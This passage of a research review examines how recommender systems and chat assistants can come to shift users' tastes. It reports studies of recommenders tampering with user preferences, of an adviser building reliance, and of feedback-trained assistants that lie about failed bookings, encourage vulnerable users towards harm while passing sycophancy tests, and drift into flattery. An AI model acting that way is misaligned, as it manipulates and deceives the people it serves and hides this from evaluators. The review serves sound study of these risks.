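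People are also less consistent than this model assumes. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, add random variation to the user's interest each time. Variation that favours neither direction slows the runaway but does not stop it. Forgetting works better. In their second model, interest in an item occasionally resets to a random starting value, which limits its expected level even if the catalogue never grows.

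The limit depends on how often people forget. With the average step of 0.005 in the simulations, a complete reset once every 100 steps keeps expected interest below about 0.5, where the chance of a click is 62%. With a reset only once every 1,000 steps, the limit is about 5, where the chance of a click is over 99%. The proof assumes that the recommender eventually settles on a fixed set of items, although the limit also held in simulations where it did not. Khritankov and Pilkevich leave estimating real rates of forgetting to later work.

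### Preference amplification

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a 2021 Facebook paper, criticises two features of Jiang and colleagues' theory. The theory has no rule for how a system chooses its recommendations, and it treats items as unrelated, so liking one thriller is no evidence that a user will like another. The paper instead uses matrix factorisation, which describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score. A positive score predicts that the user will probably like the item, and a negative score predicts the opposite. The system picks items at random, but items with higher scores are more likely to be picked.

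The paper assumes that users drift slightly towards what suits them. They like items with positive scores a little more often than the system predicts, and items with negative scores a little less often. The drift is strongest at moderate scores and fades at high ones, since people with firm opinions have less room to change.

If the items are varied enough, the only equilibrium is complete indifference, where every score is zero, and it is unstable. From any other starting point, each expected update strengthens the tastes the system attributes to the user. If the system has also made the items' features uncorrelated, each expected update raises every positive score and lowers every negative one.

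Even a very weak drift produces this result, whereas the linear loop ran away only when *b* reached 1. In the linear loop, engagement falls short of any prediction above 0.10, which lowers the next prediction. In the Facebook model, users' reactions always overshoot the prediction in whichever direction it leans, so each correction pushes the score further the same way. The model defines a user's true liking as the system's prediction plus a small push, so the proof describes a loop in which no taste formed elsewhere holds that liking in place. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary of the paper for general readers, limits the conclusion to "certain user behaviors".

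The paper also simulates a catalogue of 100,000 items, 1% of them objectionable, and a user inclined to like the objectionable ones. The chance of recommending an objectionable item kept rising, even when such items made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Ordinary items that resembled the user's early tastes led the recommender to the objectionable ones.

Facebook then ran an experiment on real users for whom videos with borderline nudity made up over a quarter of what they saw in a week. For about 37,000 of them, it cut the scores of such videos by 90%, while a control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. Over three weeks the treated group saw progressively less of this material, and the group's likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This shows that the old ranking was not getting the most interaction it could from these users, but not that their tastes had drifted,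 because cutting a video's score reduces how often people see it whether or not their tastes change.

### How much a feed explores

How a recommender spreads its choices can determine whether early reactions matter. In Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath's *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2025), a user's tastes move towards whatever the feed shows, in steps that shrink as habits form. The recommender learns from the user's reactions as if tastes were fixed. A single setting, *a*, controls its choices. When *a* is zero, the recommender shows all items equally often, and when *a* is very high, it shows only the item with the highest estimated appeal.

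When *a* is low, there is only one final taste, whatever the user liked at first. At zero, it is the average of the catalogue. When *a* is high, there can be several final tastes, and early reactions determine which one a user reaches. Lankireddy and colleagues prove that the final taste is unique as long as *a* is below a limit that depends on the items. In their example with three items, the limit is 1, which is cautious, since three users with different starting tastes still reached the same final taste when *a* was 7. They reached different ones when *a* was 8.

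Exploration thus prevents a feed from locking in early reactions, but it does not preserve the tastes people arrive with. In this model, those tastes disappear at low values of *a*, because only the feed can change them and it pushes everyone in the same direction. At high values, an exaggerated trace of them remains. The recommender's estimate matches the user's taste exactly at every resting point, so its accuracy does not show where that taste came from.

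### Simulated crowds

The models so far follow one user at a time and allow tastes to change. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) models a whole community with fixed tastes, which isolates the effect of training on data that earlier recommendations influenced.

Chaney and colleagues simulate a community of 100 users, with ten new items arriving at each step. Each user consumes one item per step and never repeats it. Users have a good idea of what they will enjoy, but an item's position also affects their choice. An item in tenth place has about 16% of the pull it would have at the top. The simulation compares four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that ranks items by how much the user would truly enjoy them. Of the four, one recommends what is popular overall,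 one recommends what a user's friends consumed, one matches users to item attributes, and one uses matrix factorisation.

The researchers measure how alike people's behaviour becomes by pairing each user with the one the system considers most similar. They divide the number of items both users have consumed by the number at least one of them has consumed, then compare the result with the same pair's score under ideal recommendations. Some overlap is desirable, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things.

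When the recommenders trained only once, halfway through 100 steps, users' behaviour became slightly more similar than the ideal and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained at every step after the tenth, all except the random recommender made users more alike than the ideal, and the excess grew over time without making users better off. Users who benefited less generally overlapped more with their nearest neighbour. Users' tastes did not change, so retraining on the platform's own data was enough to distort what they consumed.

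Whether that counts as a loss of diversity depends on what researchers measure. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) start from about a million real Amazon purchase records from 2,191 people, covering 1,561 product categories. At each simulated purchase, the customer takes something from the recommender's list with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses independently. The recommenders are retrained periodically on the growing record of purchases.

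Individual customers, mainly medium and heavy buyers, spread their purchases more evenly across the items they bought. But under most recommenders, purchases across the whole market became more concentrated on a few popular items. Both can happen if customers all branch out into the same new items. Some recommenders also made customers' purchases more alike over time, while others preserved the differences.

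However, the customers' independent choices are still partly inside the loop. Of the items a customer can consider, 40% are the most popular overall and another 40% come from the customer's own history. Both lists include earlier purchases that the recommender prompted.

### What the simulations can establish

Researchers built a feedback loop into all these simulations, so finding one in the results is not evidence that it exists on a real platform. The simulations are more useful for isolating causes. Chaney and colleagues, for example, could attribute the growing similarity to repeated training because they ran the same community with and without it. Starting from real purchases makes the first round realistic, but researchers must still decide how people respond afterwards.

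The rule a simulation uses for user behaviour can even reverse its result. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, try to reconcile two findings about extreme content. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations reach increasingly partisan or conspiratorial material, but records of real users suggest that most people who see such material reach it by other routes, such as other websites. In the paper's simulation, each user values some items more than others. Most get little from extreme content and skip it, which can lead the recommender to show less of it. The recommender gets no such signal from an automated account that accepts every suggestion.

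### Conditions that raise or lower the risk

The theory and simulations suggest several conditions to look for on a real platform.

- A stronger response to predictions raises the risk. In the linear example, capture begins when engagement rises by more than half of any increase in the prediction, and retraining stops settling when it rises by the full amount.
- Unequal responses to promotion put the ranking at risk as well as the level of engagement, as the repair video and the celebrity clip illustrate.
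- Endless repetition of the same items raises the risk if each click strengthens interest. Jiang and colleagues found that a larger catalogue slowed the runaway when the recommender had to learn about the user, but sped it up when the recommender already had perfect information.
- Boredom and forgetting lower the risk. Khritankov and Pilkevich show that occasional resets limit interest, while random variation alone does not.
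- Concentrating on the highest scores makes early reactions more decisive, according to Lankireddy and colleagues. Wider exploration reduces this danger but can erase the differences between users' original tastes.
- Frequent retraining on uncorrected data raises the risk. In a preliminary test by Chaney and colleagues, reweighting the data made users better off and their behaviour less alike. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* found that making each update smaller than the last slowed the narrowing of the feed.
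- Users who ignore recommendations they don't value lower the risk, as in the simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. This brake works only if the system records what they skip and learns from it.

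## When will a learning algorithm steer users without being told to?

A platform can drift into active capture even if nobody programs it to change its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that adding a routine training technique can make a learner benefit from changing its users, even when it is rewarded only for immediate results.

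Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. For example, an inflammatory news feed may drive moderate readers away or make those who stay more interested in inflammatory stories. Such a shift can also be a system's purpose. A collision alarm that works well changes its own data because drivers who hear it don't crash.

### Present, revealed and pursued

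Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that the word "incentive" can mean. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner actually does so.

Suppose some readers are easier to predict than others. A news recommender scored on accuracy then has an incentive to drive away the unpredictable ones, whatever algorithm the company uses. The algorithm can learn to act on this incentive only if its training gives it credit for who comes back tomorrow. Even then it may not, perhaps because it is too hard to learn which articles repel which readers.

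If a recommender leaves its users alone, that is therefore only weak evidence that it has no revealed incentive to change them, because it may not have learned how yet. To tell these cases apart, the researchers built "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. A learner that passes can still change people by accident, without any incentive to do so, which is how passive capture begins.

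### Spoiling one forecast to improve the next

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the intended answer is always 0 and 0. The second number has a variance of 1. The first normally has a variance of *σ*², but if the learner's last prediction for the second number was above 0.5, the first number is 0. The learner can therefore make its prediction of the second number worse now to get a perfect score on the first at the next step.

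If *σ*² is 1, for example, the intended answers have an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error on the first. The total falls to about 1.25, so the incentive is present. But ordinary gradient training adjusts each prediction to reduce the error at the current step, where 0.5 is worse than 0, and learners trained this way passed the test.

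The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune a model's settings. It trains many learners, each in its own copy of the task. At fixed intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. A learner whose second prediction is above 0.5 faces an easier task, so it scores well and the procedure copies it along with that habit. With large populations, learners often failed the test. Larger populations are more likely to contain a learner that has picked up the habit by chance, and shorter intervals give the procedure more chances to spread it.

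The loss function was the same throughout. What changed was the outer loop, the process that compares learners and decides which ones survive.

### Playing against one's past self

The second test is for learners that should maximise only their immediate reward. It uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the learner plays against its own previous move.

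| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but takes 1 off the next one, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round and one that always defects averages −0.5. The learner should care only about the present, so it passes the test by defecting. Cooperation here represents investing in the future against the designer's instructions, even though the word sounds virtuous.

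REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, passed when it ran alone and ignored all future rewards, but it often failed under population-based training. To find out why, Krueger and colleagues replaced the population procedure with a second REINFORCE learner that adjusted the first to maximise its total reward over an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, which suggests the outer loop's longer timescale was responsible.

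That cannot be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced some cooperation even with one-step intervals. The researchers suspect this happens because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it collects the reward for that earlier move.

Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, can make the same mistake with no outer loop. It mostly repeats its last move, so most of its experience of cooperating comes just after it has cooperated, when the reward is 0, and most of its experience of defecting comes just after it has defected, when the reward is −0.5. In 10 of 30 runs, the two estimates ended up about equal and the learner mostly cooperated. These runs had an artificial start, with one preset memory of a badly rewarded defection and a first round that counted as following cooperation. Without that start,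 Q-learning always learned to defect.

The failure may be rare, but the two-topic feed had a similar problem, with earlier exposure making topic B look like the better choice.

### Context swapping and the simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. The learners rotate through copies of the task, switching at every step. If a learner makes a sacrifice, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy, a rival for survival. In both unit tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and it eliminated them for Q-learning. The main exception was a population of ten with copying at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

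The researchers also built a toy news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts what they will click on, and the feed uses those predictions to choose the top article. Users of that type then become more interested in the article's topic, and more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interested them.

The rules of this feed make its users change under any algorithm. To test whether population-based training makes them change more, the experiment compared groups of 20 learners with and without it. The training procedure selected for accuracy every ten steps. With it, accuracy rose faster, the audience and its interests shifted faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

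More accurate recommenders might change their users more simply because they are more accurate, so it is fairer to compare learners of equal accuracy. Learners from population-based training had changed their users more than other learners when both were right more than 60% of the time, and less when both were below 60%. This pattern depended on the assumptions, appearing when the feed began with a roughly even mix of users and the mix changed faster than people's interests did.

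Context swapping failed in the news feed, where it made no significant difference to how much population-based training shifted users, and it slowed down the ordinary learners. The researchers attribute this to the copies drifting apart, so that what suits one audience is wrong for the next. Real audiences differ from the start, so this is a serious obstacle to using the method on a platform.

### How far ahead the learner looks

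Reinforcement learning usually controls the planning horizon with a discount factor, *γ* (gamma), between 0 and 1. The algorithm multiplies a reward *k* steps ahead by *γ*^*k*, so at *γ* = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

In the invented numbers for the two-topic feed, someone who isn't a fan of B clicks on 20% of A items and 10% of B items, while a fan clicks on 30% of B items. Suppose it takes 50 B items to turn a person into a fan. Compared with showing A, the platform loses an average of 0.1 clicks on each of those items and gains 0.1 on each B item after that. A learner rewarded only for the next click would therefore keep showing A. One that counts all clicks equally would switch to B for anyone who will see more than 100 items in total, about a quarter of what a typical user receives in a day on the Chinese platform that Luo and colleagues studied. With discounting, switching to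 B yields more reward in the long run if *γ* is above about 0.986.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) analyses a similar trade-off for an AI system that can only give advice and earns approval in each round. The system can give the most helpful answer or give up 0.1 of approval to send a message that makes the person more reliant on it. In the paper's example, the first such message raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. With *γ* at 0.95, those gains add up to 0.097 over the rest of a 15-round session, slightly less than the 0.1 given up, and to 0.102 over the rest of a 16-round session. The best strategy therefore never builds reliance in a 15-round session but does in a 16-round one. If the relationship never ended and reliance never faded, the best strategy would be to keep building reliance until the person followed about 47% of the advice.

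A test of a single answer would miss this difference, because the system and its reward are the same in both cases. Oberman concludes that wiping the adviser's influence often enough removes the incentive, although this also loses useful continuity and does not undo the effects of earlier advice.

An algorithm can change users' tastes substantially without planning ahead. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* models people whose tastes move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. In this model, an algorithm can get close to the highest possible ratings by finding any item the person likes slightly and recommending it repeatedly. Suppose a person's liking for an item is 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and each viewing moves their tastes by a step of 0.1 times that liking. By the paper's formula, 20 viewings raise it to about 0.81. A short-sighted learner that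 settled on this item early would produce the same change as a far-sighted one. Planning ahead matters most when a platform has to lose engagement before it can gain any.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a case that does require an early loss. They use "user tampering" to mean a recommender changing people's opinions or preferences to get more reward later. The rule for rewarding clicks stays the same, but the changed user clicks more.

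Their definition separates tampering that an algorithm could learn from tampering that it has learned. Tampering is learnable if the algorithm can influence the user's preferences and doing so would increase its reward. The algorithm exploits it if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Researchers can make this comparison directly only in a simulation, because a real platform can't train an algorithm under that condition.

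Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. They assume that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on their own side's, up to a limit of 75%. They base this on research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

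A Q-learning recommender trained on five kinds of user learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the recommendations trying out sources to identify the user's side. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. It then showed mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists centrist articles, since the simulation gave it no way to polarise them. It also used the strategy on kinds of user that were not in the training set.

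A simple rule earned similar rewards by recommending sources at random for the first third of the time and then sticking with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept arriving at the tampering strategy when a harmless one was almost as good. The same result suggests that a platform in this position would lose little by giving up the tampering strategy. But the researchers chose a simulated world where provoking people increases the reward, so their result shows that a standard algorithm can find such a strategy and gives little evidence of how often one exists on real feeds.

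### Is the company itself an outer loop?

Population-based training resembles the way many companies improve their products. They run A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users for several weeks, then keep the version with the best results and base the next round of changes on it. If a version changes its users in ways that raise engagement during the test, the company will tend to keep it, even if each algorithm inside it is optimised only for the next click. This is an inference from the results of Krueger and colleagues, who did not test it.

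With the two-topic feed, the length of a test could change which version a company keeps. Suppose a company compares an all-A feed with an all-B feed, starting from an audience with 10% B-fans. The all-A group clicks on 19% of items throughout. The all-B group starts at 12%, but its share of B-fans moves a tenth of the remaining way towards 90% each week. It clicks on 18.6% of items after five weeks and 19.5% after six. A company that judged by the latest figures would therefore keep A after five weeks and B after six. Neither feed involves any planning, and the staff who chose B would have seen only that it got more clicks.

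Companies run tests long enough for such effects to appear. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest test that ran from 29 April to 26 June 2025, with around 12 million users in each group. The test rewarded recommendations that users would save and come back to. Clicks on revisited items rose by about 1%, and the gain was larger over seven days than on the same day.

The analogy is limited because population-based training caused the most trouble with large populations and frequent copying, whereas a company tests fewer versions and takes weeks over each. Engineers also choose what to try and can reject a winning version they dislike. The algorithms in a test can also affect each other's results if they train on data from each other's users. Moving users between versions at random every day would resemble context swapping, but a test of long-term retention has to keep each user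 on one version.

### What large platforms run

Several companies now reward their recommenders directly for what users do later. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform. The test compared reinforcement learning, which aimed to increase engagement over a whole session, with a policy that chose each recommendation for its immediate reward. Users given the longer-horizon version watched 8.85% more videos, and watches of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. The longer horizon increased engagement, but planning within a session can do this by ordering videos better, with no lasting change in the viewer.

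Gains over longer periods are much smaller. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, used reinforcement learning to value the continuing relationship between viewers and creators, and tested the method on a fifth of its short-video users in November and December 2024. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%, and notes that even 0.02% is a great many people on an app of that size.

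Pinterest optimises for long-term rewards without reinforcement learning, which its engineers consider hard to run across products with different goals. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) describe Pinterest's method in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. The company labels each past recommendation with what the user did afterwards, such as saves, downloads and screenshots, and trains ordinary prediction models on those labels. The ranking formula then adds the predicted later rewards to the predicted immediate ones. Pinterest uses the system in its home feed, related items, search and notifications. A company can therefore optimise for users' later behaviour even if it never mentions reinforcement learning.

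One of these rewards comes close to being a reward for changing users' habits. It doubles the weight of a training example when someone engages with an item unlike any of their established interests. In a test on the home feed, the share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of use rose by 0.18%, and saves rose by 0.42%. Pinterest presents this as helping people find new uses for the site. The gains may come from matching people with interests they already had, from shaping new interests, or from both, and the figures would look the same in each case.

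Pinterest also adjusts these rewards in response to long-run results, much as an outer loop would. It first penalised recommendations that users opened and abandoned within a second. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but over a longer period engagement and retention worsened among less active users. Pinterest lowered the limit to half a second for those users, after which trends were positive for both groups.

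Wang and colleagues describe generative recommenders, a newer design that replaces several stages of ranking with a single model of a billion or more parameters. These systems have done well in live tests, but they need a lot of computing power, and optimising retention with them remains difficult. The design alone does not determine whether a system has an incentive to steer users, because a very large model trained to predict the next click is rewarded no more for changing a user than a small one is.

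The papers mainly report gains in engagement and retention. Both can rise because a recommender matches content to users better or because it shapes users, so none of these results shows a deployed recommender steering users. The papers do show that large platforms use time horizons long enough for shaping to increase the algorithm's reward, if users change easily enough.

### When the system writes the content

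A feed can show only what somebody has already made, whereas a chat assistant writes a new reply for each person and can adapt it to everything that person has said. If the assistant also learns from users' ratings, those ratings depend partly on the mood its replies have helped create.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant using the heart emoji, which users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in the second week. They trained one model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

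In live tests, a version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and a version with three times that weight received 28% more. The replies became more positive and bubbly. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, though helpfulness fell only slightly in the version with the smaller weight. When the team optimised too strongly for the reward, the model began adding farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the model had learned to write the kind of endings that attract hearts. Part of the signal then came from the system's own behaviour, although the experiment does not show that users themselves had changed.

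*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested for harmful behaviour using a language model that played the users and rated an assistant's replies. The researchers repeatedly trained the assistant on its best- and worst-rated conversations. Although the assistant had already been safety-trained, it learned harmful tactics within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had gone through. When users in a therapy-like chat said they wanted to return to drugs or violence, it encouraged them, because these users rated encouragement highly.

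Most people would presumably not reward such a reply, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The assistant learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while advising everyone else properly. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead.

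These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training. A short horizon therefore gives little protection if the influence and the reward both occur within it. A flattering reply can improve someone's mood before they rate it, whereas changing their taste in videos may take weeks. The ratings came from a language model prompted to behave in certain ways, so the experiments do not measure how often real users would reward manipulation.

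### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

OpenAI finished updating GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept such behaviour in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

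OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response, which it later called "the wrong call".

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. That would suggest optimising over a longer horizon, but press accounts complicate this remedy. According to The Decoder's summary of Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), one candidate version, known internally as HH, came out ahead in A/B tests because people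 returned to it more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* adds that the company overruled the team because users kept coming back.

If those accounts are right, the episode is the closest real case to the outer loop described above. Training on ratings may have produced the flattery, and a comparison of return visits then helped select it. OpenAI's account does not separate the two effects. It also does not show that the model changed its users, because they may have returned to a style they already liked.

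Later evidence suggests that flattery can both win approval and build reliance. Platformer describes research in which people rated chatbots more highly, trusted them more, and said they were more likely to ask them for advice again when the chatbots endorsed their behaviour. In Oberman's model, building reliance lowers approval somewhat at first, so only a patient adviser does it. But if flattery wins approval immediately and also builds reliance, even a learner that optimises only for the current reply is rewarded for flattery.

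OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said the company cared less about time spent than about whether people did what they came to do. It also said the company tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits can come from usefulness or dependence, and counting them does not distinguish the two. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them protested, partly because they found its replacement cold.

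## How much of what users do is caused by the recommender?

A recommender that has an incentive to change its users may still have little effect on them. To measure the effect, researchers have to compare what users did with what they would have done under another system. The result depends on which system the researchers choose for comparison and how long they wait.

One of the most detailed estimates for a large platform comes from Netflix. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) studied about two million of its US users over 35 days in early 2025. These users had about 7,000 films and series to choose from. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

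### What Netflix would lose

The study's model treats each day as a choice between watching one title and watching nothing. A title's appeal to a viewer is the sum of how well it fits the viewer's tastes, a bonus if the homepage recommends it, and chance. Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably enjoy them anyway, which makes the effect of a recommendation hard to isolate. To estimate that effect, the model uses the random variation that Netflix adds to its recommendations so that the recommender can learn. Two viewers whom the recommender cannot distinguish sometimes see different titles, and the model attributes the difference in their viewing to the recommendations.

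Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a five-week randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix made one category of title, such as films or unscripted shows, more prominent and others less so. When a title becomes less prominent, some of its viewers switch to other titles and some watch nothing. The model's predictions of what these viewers would do instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did.

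The researchers then used the model to estimate how engagement, the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, would change under three simpler recommenders. Engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it showed everyone the most popular ones, and by 4% if it used matrix factorisation, the kind of personalised method it had used about ten years earlier.

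On this estimate, 84% of engagement would remain if recommendations were random. The 16% loss is the effect of making recommendations random, not of removing them, since a random homepage still shows people titles. Zielnicki and colleagues think their figures for the recommender's effect are probably too low, because their model gives a random suggestion the same bonus as one from the present system. Viewers would presumably stop trusting a homepage that kept suggesting things they disliked.

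### Selection, exposure and targeting

The 16% concerns whether people watch anything at all. The study also examines why people watch a particular title that Netflix recommends to them. It compares users to whom Netflix chose to show the title with average users who did not see it recommended. The first group is much more likely to watch it, for three reasons.

- Selection is the difference that would exist without the recommendation. Netflix shows a dating series to people who were already more likely than average to watch it.
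- Exposure is the increase in viewing that would result from recommending the title to an average user.
- Targeting is the extra increase that comes from recommending the title to the chosen users instead of average ones.

Selection accounts for 51.3% of the difference, targeting for 41.9% and exposure for 6.8%. Exposure's share is small even though recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it, because that chance is very low to begin with. If 1 in 1,000 average users would watch a title without seeing it recommended, the study's percentages imply the following numbers.

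| | Viewers per 1,000 users | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Average users, title not recommended | 1.0 | |
| Added by selection | 15.1 | 51.3% |
| Added by exposure | 2.0 | 6.8% |
| Added by targeting | 12.3 | 41.9% |
| Chosen users, title recommended | 30.4 | |

About 16 in 1,000 of the chosen users would have watched the title without the recommendation, and about 30 in 1,000 watched it with the recommendation. The recommendation therefore caused roughly 47% of their viewing of it, and a different starting number would not raise that share above 48.7%.

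This is far more than 16% because people who aren't recommended one title will often watch another instead. The recommender has a modest effect on whether people watch but a large effect on what they watch. The larger figure matters more for capture because a recommender learns people's tastes mainly from which titles they choose. By this estimate, the recommender itself causes close to half of the title-level signal.

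The split between selection and targeting is less certain than the total. The model gives a recommended title the same bonus for every user, so it does not measure whether some people are more easily swayed. Users chosen to see a recommendation respond more strongly in the model because the same bonus adds more viewers among people already inclined to watch. The selection and targeting figures therefore both depend on the model's estimate of people's tastes.

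### Where the tastes came from

The model infers each person's tastes from what they have watched before, and Netflix's recommendations influenced much of that viewing. Suppose the homepage promoted a dating series to someone two years ago, and they enjoyed it and now look for similar programmes. The model counts their interest as selection, although an earlier recommendation helped to create it.

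When people repeat a choice, the earlier choice may have caused the later one, or a lasting taste may have caused both. Economists have long tried to tell these explanations apart. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in modelling how tastes develop than in separating the two. That is reasonable for a company planning its catalogue, but only the first explanation would make the recommender responsible for today's tastes.

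The randomised experiment does not settle the matter either. It tested how viewers respond when some titles become more prominent for five weeks, but those viewers' tastes had already been shaped by years of Netflix. In the terms used earlier, the study takes present users as its standard. It can estimate how much the recommender gains by matching them with titles, but it would count any passive capture as selection. The 51.3% is therefore better read as an upper limit on the part the recommender did not cause, unless earlier recommendations mostly put people off what they promoted.

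### Clicks that would have happened anyway

Platforms often give a much larger figure for their recommenders' influence. For example, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) that the recommender "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed" (quoted in Filmmaker Magazine), with search accounting for the rest. This figure describes how people reached what they watched, but not how much they would have watched or which titles they would have found by another route.

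*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) distinguishes causal clicks, which would not have happened without the recommendation, from convenience clicks, where the recommendation only saved the user some effort. In the paper's example, someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon sees a recommendation for a winter hat and clicks on it. The paper calls this a convenience click, because a person buying gloves in winter may well want a hat too and might have searched for one.

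To tell them apart, the researchers looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed roughly steady. Steady direct visits suggest interest in the recommended product has not changed, so any extra clicks on the recommendation come from people who would not otherwise have looked for it. This method rules out cases such as a television appearance that makes viewers curious about all of a writer's books.

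Suppose a book's page normally gets 100 visits a day, which produce 12 clicks on a recommendation for a second book. One day the page gets 1,000 extra visits, searches for the second book stay level, and the recommendation gets 30 extra clicks. The recommendation therefore causes about three clicks for every 100 visits. On a normal day, it causes about three of the 12 clicks, and the other nine are convenience clicks from people who would have reached the second book anyway.

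These invented numbers match the proportions that Sharma and colleagues found. Their data covered 23 million visits to Amazon by 2.1 million people over nine months in 2013 and 2014, and included more than 4,000 products with suitable jumps in traffic. Only about a quarter of clicks on recommendations were causal. About 30% of visits to product pages came through recommendations, so recommendations would have caused roughly 8% of those visits. An earlier experiment on a Latin American shopping site switched recommendations off for some of its 600,000 participants and found a similar effect of 5% to 9% on page views.

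The estimate of a quarter is for one type of recommendation, the unpersonalised list of products that other customers also bought. Products with sudden jumps in traffic were more popular than average, and e-books were over-represented. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless regard their figure as an upper limit, since shoppers on a site without recommendations would probably search harder.

That reasoning applies better to a shop than to a feed. A shopper who wants a hat can search for one. On the short-video app that Luo and colleagues studied, the next video starts by itself, and few people could have named it beforehand. Such an app probably has fewer convenience views, so recommendations could cause a much larger share of activity. Neither the Amazon study nor the Netflix study examines whether earlier recommendations gave people the interests they now search for.

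### Feeds during the 2020 election

To find lasting effects, researchers have to change what people see and then measure whether the people themselves have changed. The largest body of such work concerns politics. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to alter the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual ranking with a newest-first feed.

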